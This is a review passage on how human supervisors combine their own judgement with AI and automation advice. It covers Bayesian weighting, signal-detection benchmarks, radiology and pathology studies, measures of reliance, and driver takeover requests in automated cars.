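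People seem to look for signs that they can check a reason, though these signs can mislead them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI partners. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw answers and explanations from two AIs, and then chose a final answer. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. The finding was observational, so the explanations that cited clues may also have come with easier questions or better answers.

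The same study examined which features of an explanation predicted that people would choose it and which predicted that it was right. Quotations were a good predictor of people's choices. The best predictors of a right answer were an understanding of the question and coherent reasoning. Citing evidence from the question was among the strongest predictors of both. A quotation helps supervisors check an explanation only if they compare it with the source.

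A reason can support a decision without accurately describing how the system reached it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes between how plausible an explanation is to people, how useful it is to them and how faithful it is to the model's actual process. Faithfulness may not matter for checking a single answer. For example, a valid path to an exit proves that the exit is right even if the system guessed the exit and drew the path afterwards.

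Faithfulness matters when supervisors use an explanation to predict where the system will fail next. Suppose the scanner's explanations point to wires, but its flags depend on the density of the object beside the wires. The officer can still check each flagged bag by looking at the outlined area. But an officer who believes the explanations may expect the scanner to catch a device with wires and little dense material, and may not look closely at a bag that isn't flagged.

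## Combining the system's prediction with the supervisor's own evidence

An officer who examines a flagged bag has both the scanner's alarm and what they can see themselves as evidence. Following only the more convincing one wastes the other. Bayes' rule gives the best way to combine them, so researchers can compare people's decisions with the best they could have made.

### Adding up the evidence

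Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence in turn. With logarithms, the multiplication becomes a sum:

log odds of a threat = log odds from the base rate + log ratio for the system's output + log ratio for the supervisor's own evidence

At an airport where 1% of bags hold a threat, an alarm from the 95% scanner raises the odds of a threat to 19 to 99, a probability of 16%. The officer then sees a shape on the image that is four times as likely to appear when there is a threat as when there isn't. This raises the odds to 76 to 99, or about 43%. In natural logarithms, the initial odds, the alarm and the shape add up to −4.6 + 2.9 + 1.4 = −0.3. On this scale, the alarm counts for about twice as much as the shape, but together they don't quite offset the rarity of threats.

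### Counting the base rate once

This calculation uses the 1% base rate only once. An officer who knows that threats are rare might lower the 16% shown on the screen to account for all the harmless bags. Applying the base rate a second time would reduce the odds to 76 to 9,801 and the probability to under 1%. An officer who searches only bags above the 2% threshold would then let through a bag with a 43% chance of holding a threat.

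The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Suppose the designers set up the scanner using test bags, half of which held a threat, so it displays 95% after an alarm. That figure is correct for the test bags, but threats are rarer at the airport. An officer who combines the 95% with the evidence of the shape will get 99%, when the right answer at the airport is 43%.

Designers who display a probability therefore need to state whether it already includes a base rate, and which one. If the base rate at work differs from the one in testing, software can correct the figure:

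corrected odds = displayed odds × (odds of a threat at work / odds of a threat in testing)

For the scanner, this gives odds of 19 × (1/99), or about 0.19, which is again a probability of 16%. Displaying only the ratio of 19 and letting the officer combine it with the base rate seems unwise, since the radiologists whom Branch and colleagues tested hardly responded to base rates.

### The best that two judges can do

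The sum also assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that among harmless bags, and also among dangerous ones, the scanner's output doesn't help predict what the officer will see. This is nearly true if the officer opens the bag, but it may not be if the officer looks at the same X-ray image. If the shape that the officer noticed also set off the alarm, it adds no new evidence and the probability stays at 16%.

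For independent judges whose evidence follows bell curves of equal width, the best joint sensitivity is

joint d′ = √(d′_person² + d′_system²)

The squares come from Pythagoras' theorem. On a graph with the person's evidence along one axis and the system's along the other, dangerous bags lie, on average, d′_person farther than safe bags along the first axis and d′_system farther along the second. The joint d′ is the straight-line distance between the two groups' averages. A person with a d′ of 2 and a system with a d′ of 3 can reach 3.6 together. If both kinds of bag are equally common, the person alone is right 84% of the time, the system 93% and the ideal pair about 96%.

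Overlap usually reduces the gain. If ρ is the correlation between the judges' evidence among bags of the same kind, then

joint d′² = (d′_person² + d′_system² − 2ρ × d′_person × d′_system) / (1 − ρ²)

If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the same pair reaches a d′ of only 3.06. At a correlation of two-thirds, the pair reaches exactly 3, so the person contributes nothing. A weaker supervisor with a d′ of 1.5 but independent errors would bring the pair to 3.35. An organisation choosing supervisors should therefore consider whether they make different mistakes from the system, as well as how many they make.

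### How far people fall short

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured the gap between people's performance and this ideal. In three experiments, 113 people did the dot-colour task that they later used to compare formats, alone and with an aid. The aid had a d′ of 3 and was right 93% of the time. In two of the experiments, it also showed how strong its evidence was. Participants knew how accurate the aid was, had 50 practice trials with it, and learned after every trial whether they were right.

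Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid, but they would have done better still by copying the aid's answers. Bartlett and McCarley compared the participants' aided sensitivity (d′) with the d′ that seven strategies would have produced.

| Strategy | What the person does | How far participants fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Best weighting | Averages both strengths of evidence, giving the better judge more weight | 1.00 |
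| Equal weighting | Averages both strengths of evidence equally | 0.92 |
| Best shift of threshold | Requires less evidence to agree with the aid than to contradict it, by the ideal amount | 0.69 |
| Either is enough | Answers "orange" if the person or the aid would | 0.46 |
| Better judge decides | Always follows whichever is more accurate | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | Accepts the aid's answer on a random 93% of trials | 0.11 |
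| Coin toss | Tosses a coin when the two disagree | −0.27 |

The coin toss was the only strategy that participants clearly outperformed. Their performance came closest to probability matching, but the pattern of their answers did not fit it. Bartlett and McCarley think it more likely that people moved their threshold in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. They suggest that designers can still use probability matching to predict roughly how well people will do with an aid.

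Seeing how strong the aid's evidence was did not help people, although they could simply have accepted its answer when the evidence was strong and trusted their own eyes when it was weak. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that people may have ignored this information to save effort. A points system in the third experiment did not clearly improve their use of the aid, though stronger incentives might.

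Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2022), in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, replicated the shortfall found with coloured dots in people who looked for knives in X-ray images of luggage, again with a 93% reliable aid. The shortfall may be partly because the partner is a machine. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports that people working with an aid were substantially less efficient than pairs of people working together. One possible reason is that two people can discuss how sure they are.

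### Why better aids leave more unused

In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2020), Bartlett and McCarley repeated the test with aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved people's performance. However, people's use of the 60% aid was close to ideal, while they used the other two very inefficiently.

The formula for joint sensitivity explains this odd result. The table applies the formula to an imaginary person with a d′ of 2, who is right 84.1% of the time when working alone.

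| Aid's reliability | Aid's d′ | Best joint accuracy | Accuracy lost by ignoring the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5 | 84.9% | 0.8 points |
| 85% | 2.1 | 92.5% | 8.4 points |
| 96% | 3.5 | 97.8% | 13.7 points |

Someone who ignores every aid will look almost ideal with the first and very inefficient with the third, even though their behaviour is the same. High efficiency with a poor aid is therefore not evidence of good judgement about when to follow it.

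Harder tasks have a similar effect, because a person with weaker evidence has more to gain from the aid. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty among 127 people. Participants fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is also when an organisation has most reason to buy an aid.

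### Radiologists with an AI and a patient's history

Participants in the dots task had no information except the image. Supervisors at work often have information that the system lacks, and Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether professionals can combine such information with an AI's predictions. They asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients and estimate the probability of various conditions. The radiologists saw only the X-ray for some patients, and for others they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had been trained on about 224,000 X-rays and did not receive the histories.

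Agarwal and colleagues scored the answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, since many of these conditions have no definitive test. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Yet seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average, whereas seeing the patients' histories reduced their average error by 4%. The participants did take the AI into account, because seeing its predictions reduced the gap between their estimates and its own by 18%.

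The average combined a gain with a loss. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and got worse when its probability was in the middle of the scale. Extra information should never make an ideal reasoner worse on average, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for mistakes in how the radiologists combined the evidence. The model that best fitted their answers was

log odds reported = 0.26 × log ratio for the AI's prediction + 0.88 × log odds from the radiologist's own reading

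If the supervisor's evidence is independent of the system's prediction, both weights should be 1. Suppose a radiologist alone would put the probability of a condition at 20%, and the AI's prediction is four times as likely if the condition is present as if it is absent. The correct probability is then 50%, but a radiologist with the fitted weights would say about 30%.

Underweighting the AI's prediction wastes information, but it cannot explain why some predictions did harm, since even a small adjustment toward the correct answer is an improvement. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to a second mistake, in which the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading although both came from the same X-ray.

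Treating an AI's prediction as separate from one's own evidence can move a judgment in the wrong direction. In a hypothetical case, a condition affects 10% of patients, a radiologist is 60% sure that a patient has it, and the AI predicts a 30% chance. Because 30% is three times the base rate, a radiologist who treats the prediction as separate evidence will become more confident. But if the AI usually predicts about 70% for X-rays that look like this one to the radiologist, 30% is unexpectedly low and should make the radiologist less confident. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5% of assessments, treating the prediction as separate evidence called for an adjustment in the opposite direction from the correct one. In those cases, the AI's help increased the radiologists' average error.

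They conclude that a hospital should usually assign a case to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and seldom to both. For one common finding, a cloudy area in the lung, the best policy would involve radiologists in 51% of cases if a missed diagnosis were serious enough, mostly without the AI's help. If radiologists could learn to combine the evidence correctly, many more cases would benefit from using both the AI and a radiologist. The experiment used a 2019 model that had access only to the image. A newer model that also used the patient's history would change both the information behind the AI's prediction and what the radiologist could add.

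### Asking for the supervisor's judgement first

If supervisors record their judgement before they see the system's, software can combine the two. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, did this with 171 neuroscience experts and three versions of Llama 2, a language model. Each judge had to pick the real summary of a neuroscience study over one with altered results. The software took each judge's answer and confidence and learned how much weight to give them:

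log odds of the first option = constant + w_person × person's signed confidence + w_model × model's signed confidence

The confidence is positive if the judge chose the first option and negative if they chose the second. The experts were slightly less accurate than the models, but adding an expert improved every combination of models. Yáñez and colleagues say this was because the judges tended to be right more often when they were more confident, and because different cases were hard for the experts and for the models.

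The results are less encouraging when the person does the combining. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025), 121 people read short summaries of company announcements and predicted whether the share price would rise or fall. They then saw an AI's prediction, with a stated accuracy of 51% or 80%, and made a final choice. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer when it contradicted theirs.

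| Confidence in their first answer | AI described as 51% accurate | AI described as 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| High | 16% | 30% |
| Low | 40% | 45% |

People sensibly switched to the AI's answer more often when they were unsure. But they still kept their own answer most of the time when an AI described as 80% accurate contradicted them. If that description were true and people's errors were independent of the AI's, someone who is right 70% of the time should expect the AI to be right in 63% of disagreements, and so should switch unless they have a particular reason not to.

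Takayanagi and colleagues estimate that adjusting people's confidence could improve team performance by nearly 50%. The figure comes from comparing how often confident and unsure people accepted the AI's answers, and does not measure a rise in accuracy. The researchers also did not change anyone's confidence, so an intervention might achieve much less.

Everyone in this study answered first, so it cannot show whether doing so helps. Agarwal and colleagues offer some evidence. In one of their three designs, radiologists read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it, while in another they never saw the same patient twice. They found no sign that the order affected the quality of the diagnoses. Bartlett and McCarley also cite earlier evidence that people depend on an aid to a similar degree whether its advice comes before or after the image. Answering first therefore seems more useful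 for keeping an independent record than for improving how people use the advice. An officer with two seconds per bag also does not have time to answer first.

### When teams beat their better member

Across many tasks, people working with an AI tend to do better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two does better alone, the person or the AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis of 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

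| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that illustrates the last two rows. The experiments used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. On photographs of birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%.

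People could reach 69% accuracy on the hotel reviews by copying the AI on a random 78% of them, so that result doesn't require skill in choosing when to follow the AI. For birds, randomly mixing answers that were 81% and 73% accurate couldn't give 90% accuracy, so people must have recognised many of the cases in which they or the AI were wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

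The average also depended on the type of task. It was negative when teams chose between fixed options (g = −0.27) and positive when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = +0.19), though the positive average was not significantly different from zero. Displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the findings apply well to supervisors. They apply less well to current AI, because all the experiments date from before mid-2023.

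In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that these experiments gave people little chance to learn. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that the typical study had a single session of 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

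Teams in those conditions did slightly better than their better member (g of +0.12), while teams without feedback did slightly worse (−0.17). Neither figure differed clearly from zero, and the evidence that they differed from each other was tentative. The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its answers, with teams averaging +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can find out which ones to believe.

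This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is correlational. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, and only 24 of the 370 effects came from conditions with both feedback and explanations. In Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, participants got feedback after every trial and still did worse than the aid alone, which suggests that feedback alone isn't enough. It may help only when people can see something in each case that indicates whether the system is right, and when they use that information.

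Berger and colleagues cite an argument by Hullman and colleagues that some experiments provide too little information for even an ideal decision-maker to identify the right answer. In those experiments, participants' failure to beat the AI is not evidence of bias.

### When the system is much the stronger party

A weak partner can still help in theory, but not by much. If the system has a d′ of 3 and the supervisor a d′ of 1, the best joint figure is 3.16, which raises accuracy from 93.3% to 94.3% when both kinds of case are equally common. To get even that, the pair has to give the system three times as much weight as the supervisor. If it weights them equally, the joint d′ is

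(d′_person + d′_system) / √2

which comes to 2.83, less than the system achieves alone. In general, equal weighting does harm when the supervisor's d′ is below about 41% of the system's.

Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, a supervisor is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. If there are two possible answers, they disagree on 32 cases in 100, and the system is right in 28 or 29 of these. Overruling the system in a random half of the disagreements lowers accuracy from 95% to 82.5%. To raise accuracy above 95%, the supervisor has to identify the three or four cases in which the system is wrong.

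Yáñez and colleagues left out the best language models because adding a person to a vastly superior model might not have helped. Their experiments used models from 2023, so adding an expert's answer to a current model could help much less.

The supervisor may still be able to contribute facts that the system lacks. In the radiology experiment, the patient histories were valuable because the AI had never seen them. A supervisor can pass such facts to the system, or check whether it has missed one, without having to read images better than it does. Organisations can also assign some cases to the system and others to the supervisor. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists did better than the AI where the AI was uncertain, even though most of them did worse overall.

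Vaccaro and colleagues likewise recommend giving each party the parts of a task that it does better, but only three of their 106 experiments tried this. On average, those teams outperformed their stronger member (g = +0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the result doesn't establish whether dividing tasks this way helps.

### Measuring appropriate dependence

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that tried to measure whether people rely on AI appropriately. It uses an earlier definition, that people rely on AI appropriately if they can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Over-reliance then means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice.

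Trust scales are quick to use and suit any task, and 20 of the 22 studies included scales or other subjective measures. But a rating covers the whole system, so it doesn't show which advice the person would follow. Raees and Papangelis note that someone may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them. Counting how often people agree with the system doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't separate advice that changed their minds from advice that matched what they already thought.

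The switching rate removes this confusion by looking only at disagreements. It requires the person to answer before seeing the advice, as in the share-price study:

switching rate = disagreements in which the person adopts the system's answer / all disagreements

Researchers calculate how often people switch to advice they initially disagreed with, separately for right and wrong advice. Ideally, people would always switch when the advice is right and never when it is wrong. The two rates show whether people can tell good advice from bad, but not how often each kind of disagreement occurs.

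For example, suppose an aid is right on 90 bags out of 100 and two officers are each right on 70, with independent errors. Each officer will disagree with the aid 27 times when it is right and 7 times when it is wrong. The first officer switches to the aid's answer in 90% of both kinds of disagreement. The second switches in 60% of the disagreements where the aid is right and 10% of those where it is wrong. The second officer is far better at telling right advice from wrong, but gets 85 or 86 correct answers, while the first gets 88. An officer who always accepted the aid's answer would get 90.

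Splitting the rate by outcome also counts some reasonable decisions as over-reliance. An officer who accepts advice that is 95% likely to be right has usually made the correct choice, but the measure will record over-reliance in the 5% of cases where the advice is wrong. The rate excludes cases in which the person and the system made the same mistake, although these may be the most dangerous. Twenty of the 22 studies asked people for their own answer before showing them the system's, so the results may not apply to workplaces where people see the system's output from the start.

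Decision-theoretic measures compare people's results with what an ideal decision-maker could have achieved with the same information. Guo and colleagues proposed a framework of this kind in 2024. One simple version is

share of possible gain = (payoff achieved − payoff of baseline) / (best possible payoff − payoff of baseline)

This measure takes account of how often each situation occurs and how serious each mistake is, and it does not count unavoidable errors against people. However, the choice of baseline can hide a failure. Bartlett and McCarley's participants were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid, while the ideal combination would have been right about 96% of the time. They therefore achieved half of the possible gain over their unaided performance. But the aid alone was right 93% of the time, so against that baseline they lost about three points when they could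 have gained about three.

The best possible payoff can also be hard to establish, because researchers have to know or estimate how the person's evidence relates to the system's. Agarwal and colleagues could do this only by having the same radiologists assess the same patients with and without the AI. A single score also doesn't show what caused a loss. A supervisor who ignores a good system can get the same score as one who follows it on the wrong cases, but the two need different help.

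Both switching rates and decision-theoretic measures depend on knowing the right answer, and experts may not agree on it. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), radiologists looked for 33 kinds of finding in X-rays with an AI's help. A finding counted as present if at least half of 10 to 13 other radiologists had marked it. Those radiologists agreed only weakly, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some of the apparent over-reliance in such a study could come from cases where a person and an AI agreed on a finding that a narrow majority of experts had missed.

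## Informing a person who must take over within seconds

The driver of an automated car sometimes has only a few seconds to take over, whereas a radiologist can usually study an image before deciding how far to trust an AI's advice. The largest body of research on sudden handovers is about automated driving. With partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. With conditional automation, the driver may read or watch a film until the car gives a takeover request, a signal to resume control. The lead time is the time between this request and the car reaching the hazard.

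### From the request to safe control

After a takeover request, the driver has to notice the signal, look up, understand the traffic, choose a response, and then steer or brake. These steps overlap, and drivers can have their hands back on the wheel before they know what is wrong. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, therefore counts takeover time up to the first deliberate input. Researchers usually define this as turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%.

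A driver who looks up quickly may still decide slowly. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers with better situation awareness redirected their eyes and switched driving modes sooner. But situation awareness explained little of the variation in takeover time after the researchers accounted for spare mental capacity. Drivers with less spare capacity took longer to take over.

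Liang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues (2019) in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, although the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In a real emergency the distance matters more than the time. At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), a seven-second warning gives the driver 210 metres. If the driver responds after t seconds by braking hard, the car needs

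stopping distance = v × t + v² / 2a

where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. At 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, the braking itself takes 64 metres. The table shows what happens if there is a stationary obstacle at the end of the 210 metres.

| Driver brakes after | Distance left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 seconds | 128 m | Stops with 64 m to spare |
| 4 seconds | 90 m | Stops with 26 m to spare |
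| 5 seconds | 60 m | Hits the obstacle at 28 km/h |
| 6 seconds | 30 m | Hits the obstacle at 79 km/h |

The car travels 30 metres during each second the driver spends reading. A driver who brakes after four seconds stops short of the obstacle, but one who spends another second reading a message before braking hits it.

Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, so a warning timed for the average driver will come too late for some. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), young drivers with nothing else to do took an average of 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A driver two standard deviations slower than the dense-traffic average would have taken nearly six seconds. The meta-analysis *Overall effects of non-driving related activities’ characteristics on takeover performance* found longer takeover times after activities that occupied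 the driver's hands or blocked their view of the road.

### How much warning drivers need

Drivers take over more slowly when they get more warning. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) cites earlier research in which each additional second of lead time added about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to takeover time. Gold and colleagues (2013) found a somewhat larger increase, from an average of 2.10 seconds with a five-second warning to 2.89 seconds with a seven-second warning. Drivers given the longer warning still had more time left before the hazard, 4.1 seconds instead of 2.9, so a fast takeover is poor evidence that the takeover was safe. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier studies that found takeover quality also depends on the driver's mental load and understanding of the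 situation.

Many experiments use a lead time of seven seconds, but Gold and colleagues found that drivers still had low situation awareness with that much warning. Liang and colleagues tabulate studies that recommend lead times from 5 to 15 seconds. They propose that the car should instead predict how long the driver will need and add a buffer. From the tabulated studies, they estimate an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. A car moving at 30 metres a second would travel about 260 metres in that total time.

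This estimate is a weak guide because the average buffer depends heavily on which lead times the researchers chose to test. In 8 of the 11 studies in the table, the recommended lead time was at least as long as the longest one they tested.

A warning can also come too early. Wan and Wu (2018) tested lead times from 3 to 60 seconds and judged 10 seconds acceptable, since safety improved little beyond a certain point. Huang and Pitts (2022) point out that a driver who sees nothing wrong may take an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. But older people in another study preferred 45 seconds to 15, so how early is too early probably varies between drivers and may depend on whether they know what the warning is for.

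### Showing uncertainty before the emergency

Information shown before an emergency takes up some of the driver's attention but does not delay braking. Several researchers have therefore tested displays that show how well the automation is performing while it is still in control, much as the icing display did for pilots.

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, showed simulator drivers who had other tasks to do a schematic face with an uncertain expression whenever the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol had more time left before a collision, and they were more aware of the situation and of the automation's fallibility. They also trusted the automation more, which is reasonable because a system that signals when it is uncertain deserves more trust than an otherwise identical one that does not.

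Helldin and colleagues (2013) used seven bars on the instrument panel instead of a single symbol. Drivers who had the bars spent longer looking away from the road than drivers without them, but took over faster. They seem to have used the bars to decide when they could safely look away.

*Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) reports the most detailed of these experiments. Thirty-four people sat in a driving simulator for 20 minutes while the car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph (31 metres a second). They searched for targets on a tablet as the fog outside thickened and thinned. A control group had no display, while the other group saw an animated heartbeat with a number that rose from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog. The screen flashed red for half a second at each rise. Near the end, a takeover request gave everyone seven seconds to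 avoid a stationary vehicle while another car was overtaking.

The table compares the two groups. Minimum time to collision is the closest the car came to hitting the obstacle, measured as the time left before impact if the car had kept its speed and course.

| Measure | No display | Heartbeat display |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | 2.36 s | 2.09 s |
| Minimum time to collision | 1.64 s | 2.77 s |
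| Strongest sideways acceleration | 2.45 m/s² | 1.64 m/s² |

The difference in takeover time was not statistically significant, and at that speed it amounts to only 8 metres of travel. But people with the display had a wider margin and swerved less sharply, and both of these differences were significant. They probably did better because they already knew more about the traffic when the request came.

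Eye-tracking supports this explanation. In the 40 seconds before the request, when the fog was thickest, people with the heartbeat shifted about 22% of their time from the tablet to the road, while the control group did not change how it divided its attention. People with the heartbeat also trusted the car less as the fog thickened. The control group's trust did not vary with the fog, even though they could see it through the windscreen.

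The heartbeat display had drawbacks throughout the drive. Drivers who had it spent 12% of the time before the takeover request looking at it. They found fewer targets on the tablet, even in clear air, and reported more effort. Several disliked having to keep checking the display for changes, and people might stop checking it after months of uneventful driving.

The experiment tested the display under favourable conditions. Each driver took over only once, after the heartbeat had been at its maximum for 40 seconds. A system can also fail when its confidence is high, and a driver who relied on a slow heartbeat might then be less prepared than one with no display. The red flash also worked as an early alarm, so a simple chime at the start of the fog might have produced much of the same benefit without the constant checking.

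### Advance notice of a planned handover

Some handovers are predictable because the car's map shows where automated driving will have to end. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) tested such handovers with 32 people who had to take over before leaving a motorway. Some requests were a single command, while others had three stages: information, a warning and then the command.

When the takeover request came in three stages, people looked at the road and took over faster, and they were better prepared to drive. They also reported more trust and less mental workload. The improvement was especially large for people who waited for the final command before acting but had apparently taken in the earlier messages. A car that detects a hazard only seven seconds ahead cannot give this much notice, but many handovers at exits and the ends of mapped roads need not be emergencies.

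### What to put in the request

During an urgent request, the driver needs to watch the road, which favours sound and touch over text. *The Effectiveness of Unimodal and Multimodal Warnings on Drivers’ Response Time* (2025) combined 60 articles on driving warnings of all kinds. Compared with no warning, sounds (g = 0.98) and vibrations (g = 0.77) both shortened response times substantially, while visual warnings alone brought no significant benefit. Sound and vibration together worked better than a single kind of signal, but using all three kinds did not significantly improve on using two. The confidence intervals were wide (0.34 to 1.61 for sound), so it is uncertain whether sound works better than vibration.

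*Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026), a later meta-analysis of 19 studies, looked only at takeover requests. It found that drivers generally responded faster to vibrations than to visual signals, particularly when they were busy with something visual. They often responded faster to vibrations in the hands than in the seat, though this depended on the situation. For example, a driver holding a tablet would not feel the steering wheel vibrate.

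A sound can also inform drivers without requiring them to read anything. In *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, drivers began to steer sooner and took over better when the warning sound was directional. Sounds that pointed towards the free lane worked slightly better than other directional sounds.

Naming the required action also helps, but perhaps only a little. Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, had 45 people watch videos of a moving car and press buttons to change lane or speed. A cue that named the coming task cut the average response from 628 to 585 milliseconds, which saves 1.3 metres of travel at 30 metres a second. The time saved fell from 50 to 37 milliseconds when another task interrupted people after the cue.

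The benefit could be larger on a real road, where the driver would otherwise have to work out what to do. Participants in this experiment never had to judge the traffic, because an instruction with the correct action always followed the cue. Since no instruction was wrong, the experiment also cannot show how much harm a wrong one would do. Sarter and Schroeder's pilots did worse with wrong commands than with wrong descriptions, and a driver told to change lanes has even less time to find out that the lane is occupied.

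The reason for a takeover request takes longer to absorb than a sound or a one-word command. Chen, Li and Chen (2026), in *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays*, tested whether presenting the information in stages helps. Twenty-one drivers watched videos with messages projected over the road. One version showed the request, the reason and the recommended manoeuvre all at once. The other showed the request first, the reason after 1.5 seconds and the manoeuvre after 3 seconds. Drivers searched the screen less with the staged version and found it easier to use.

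Nobody in this study took over a car, and in a real takeover the timing would be a serious drawback. A car travelling at 30 metres a second would cover 90 of its 210 metres in the three seconds before the manoeuvre appeared. Many drivers would already have begun to act by then, since the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis was 2.72 seconds. Staging seems better suited to planned handovers, where the system can give the reason a minute before the command.

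### AI advice under time pressure

Supervisors outside cars also have to judge advice in a hurry. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. The experts first worked alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside them. In each session, they had a time limit for half of the images.

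The AI improved accuracy overall and reduced the harm from time pressure. But in about 7% of cases, an expert who had answered correctly alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. Earlier medical studies had found rates of 6% to 11%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Some reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI, since the same person can estimate the same image differently two weeks apart.

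Researchers often measure how far advice moves a numerical estimate with

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

An expert who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a related statistical model, in which the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's first estimate did. The AI's influence grew under time pressure but remained slightly smaller than that of the expert's first estimate. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

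Giving advice more weight under pressure can be the right policy. If the two estimates are unbiased and have independent errors, with typical sizes s_person and s_system, the best weight for the advice is

best weight = s_person² / (s_person² + s_system²)

When the person and the advice both typically miss by 10 percentage points, the advice should get a weight of 0.5. If hurrying increases the person's typical error to 15 points, the best weight rises to 0.69. Weighting advice this way improves accuracy on average but makes the damage worse whenever the advice is badly wrong. Rosbach and colleagues' results fit that pattern, so they do not show that the experts used the AI poorly.

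*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, gives more reason for concern. Pathologists followed the AI more closely when its estimate was near their own. Under time pressure, they followed it more overall, and the distance between the two estimates mattered less. The researchers interpret this as weaker confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. But a large disagreement also suggests that one of the estimates is wrong, and the hurried pathologists seem to have paid less attention to it.

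Pressure can make people rely on automation more or less. Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which people depended more on automation when time was short (Rice and colleagues, 2008) and another in which they depended on it less (Rieger and Manzey, 2022). Busy pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's study were more likely to follow wrong advice, while busy participants in Manzey's chemical-plant study ignored more alarms. This may be because pressure mainly reduces checking, so people fall back on what they already think of the system. If so, they need information about the system's weak points before the pressure starts.

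### What a driver knew before a fatal crash

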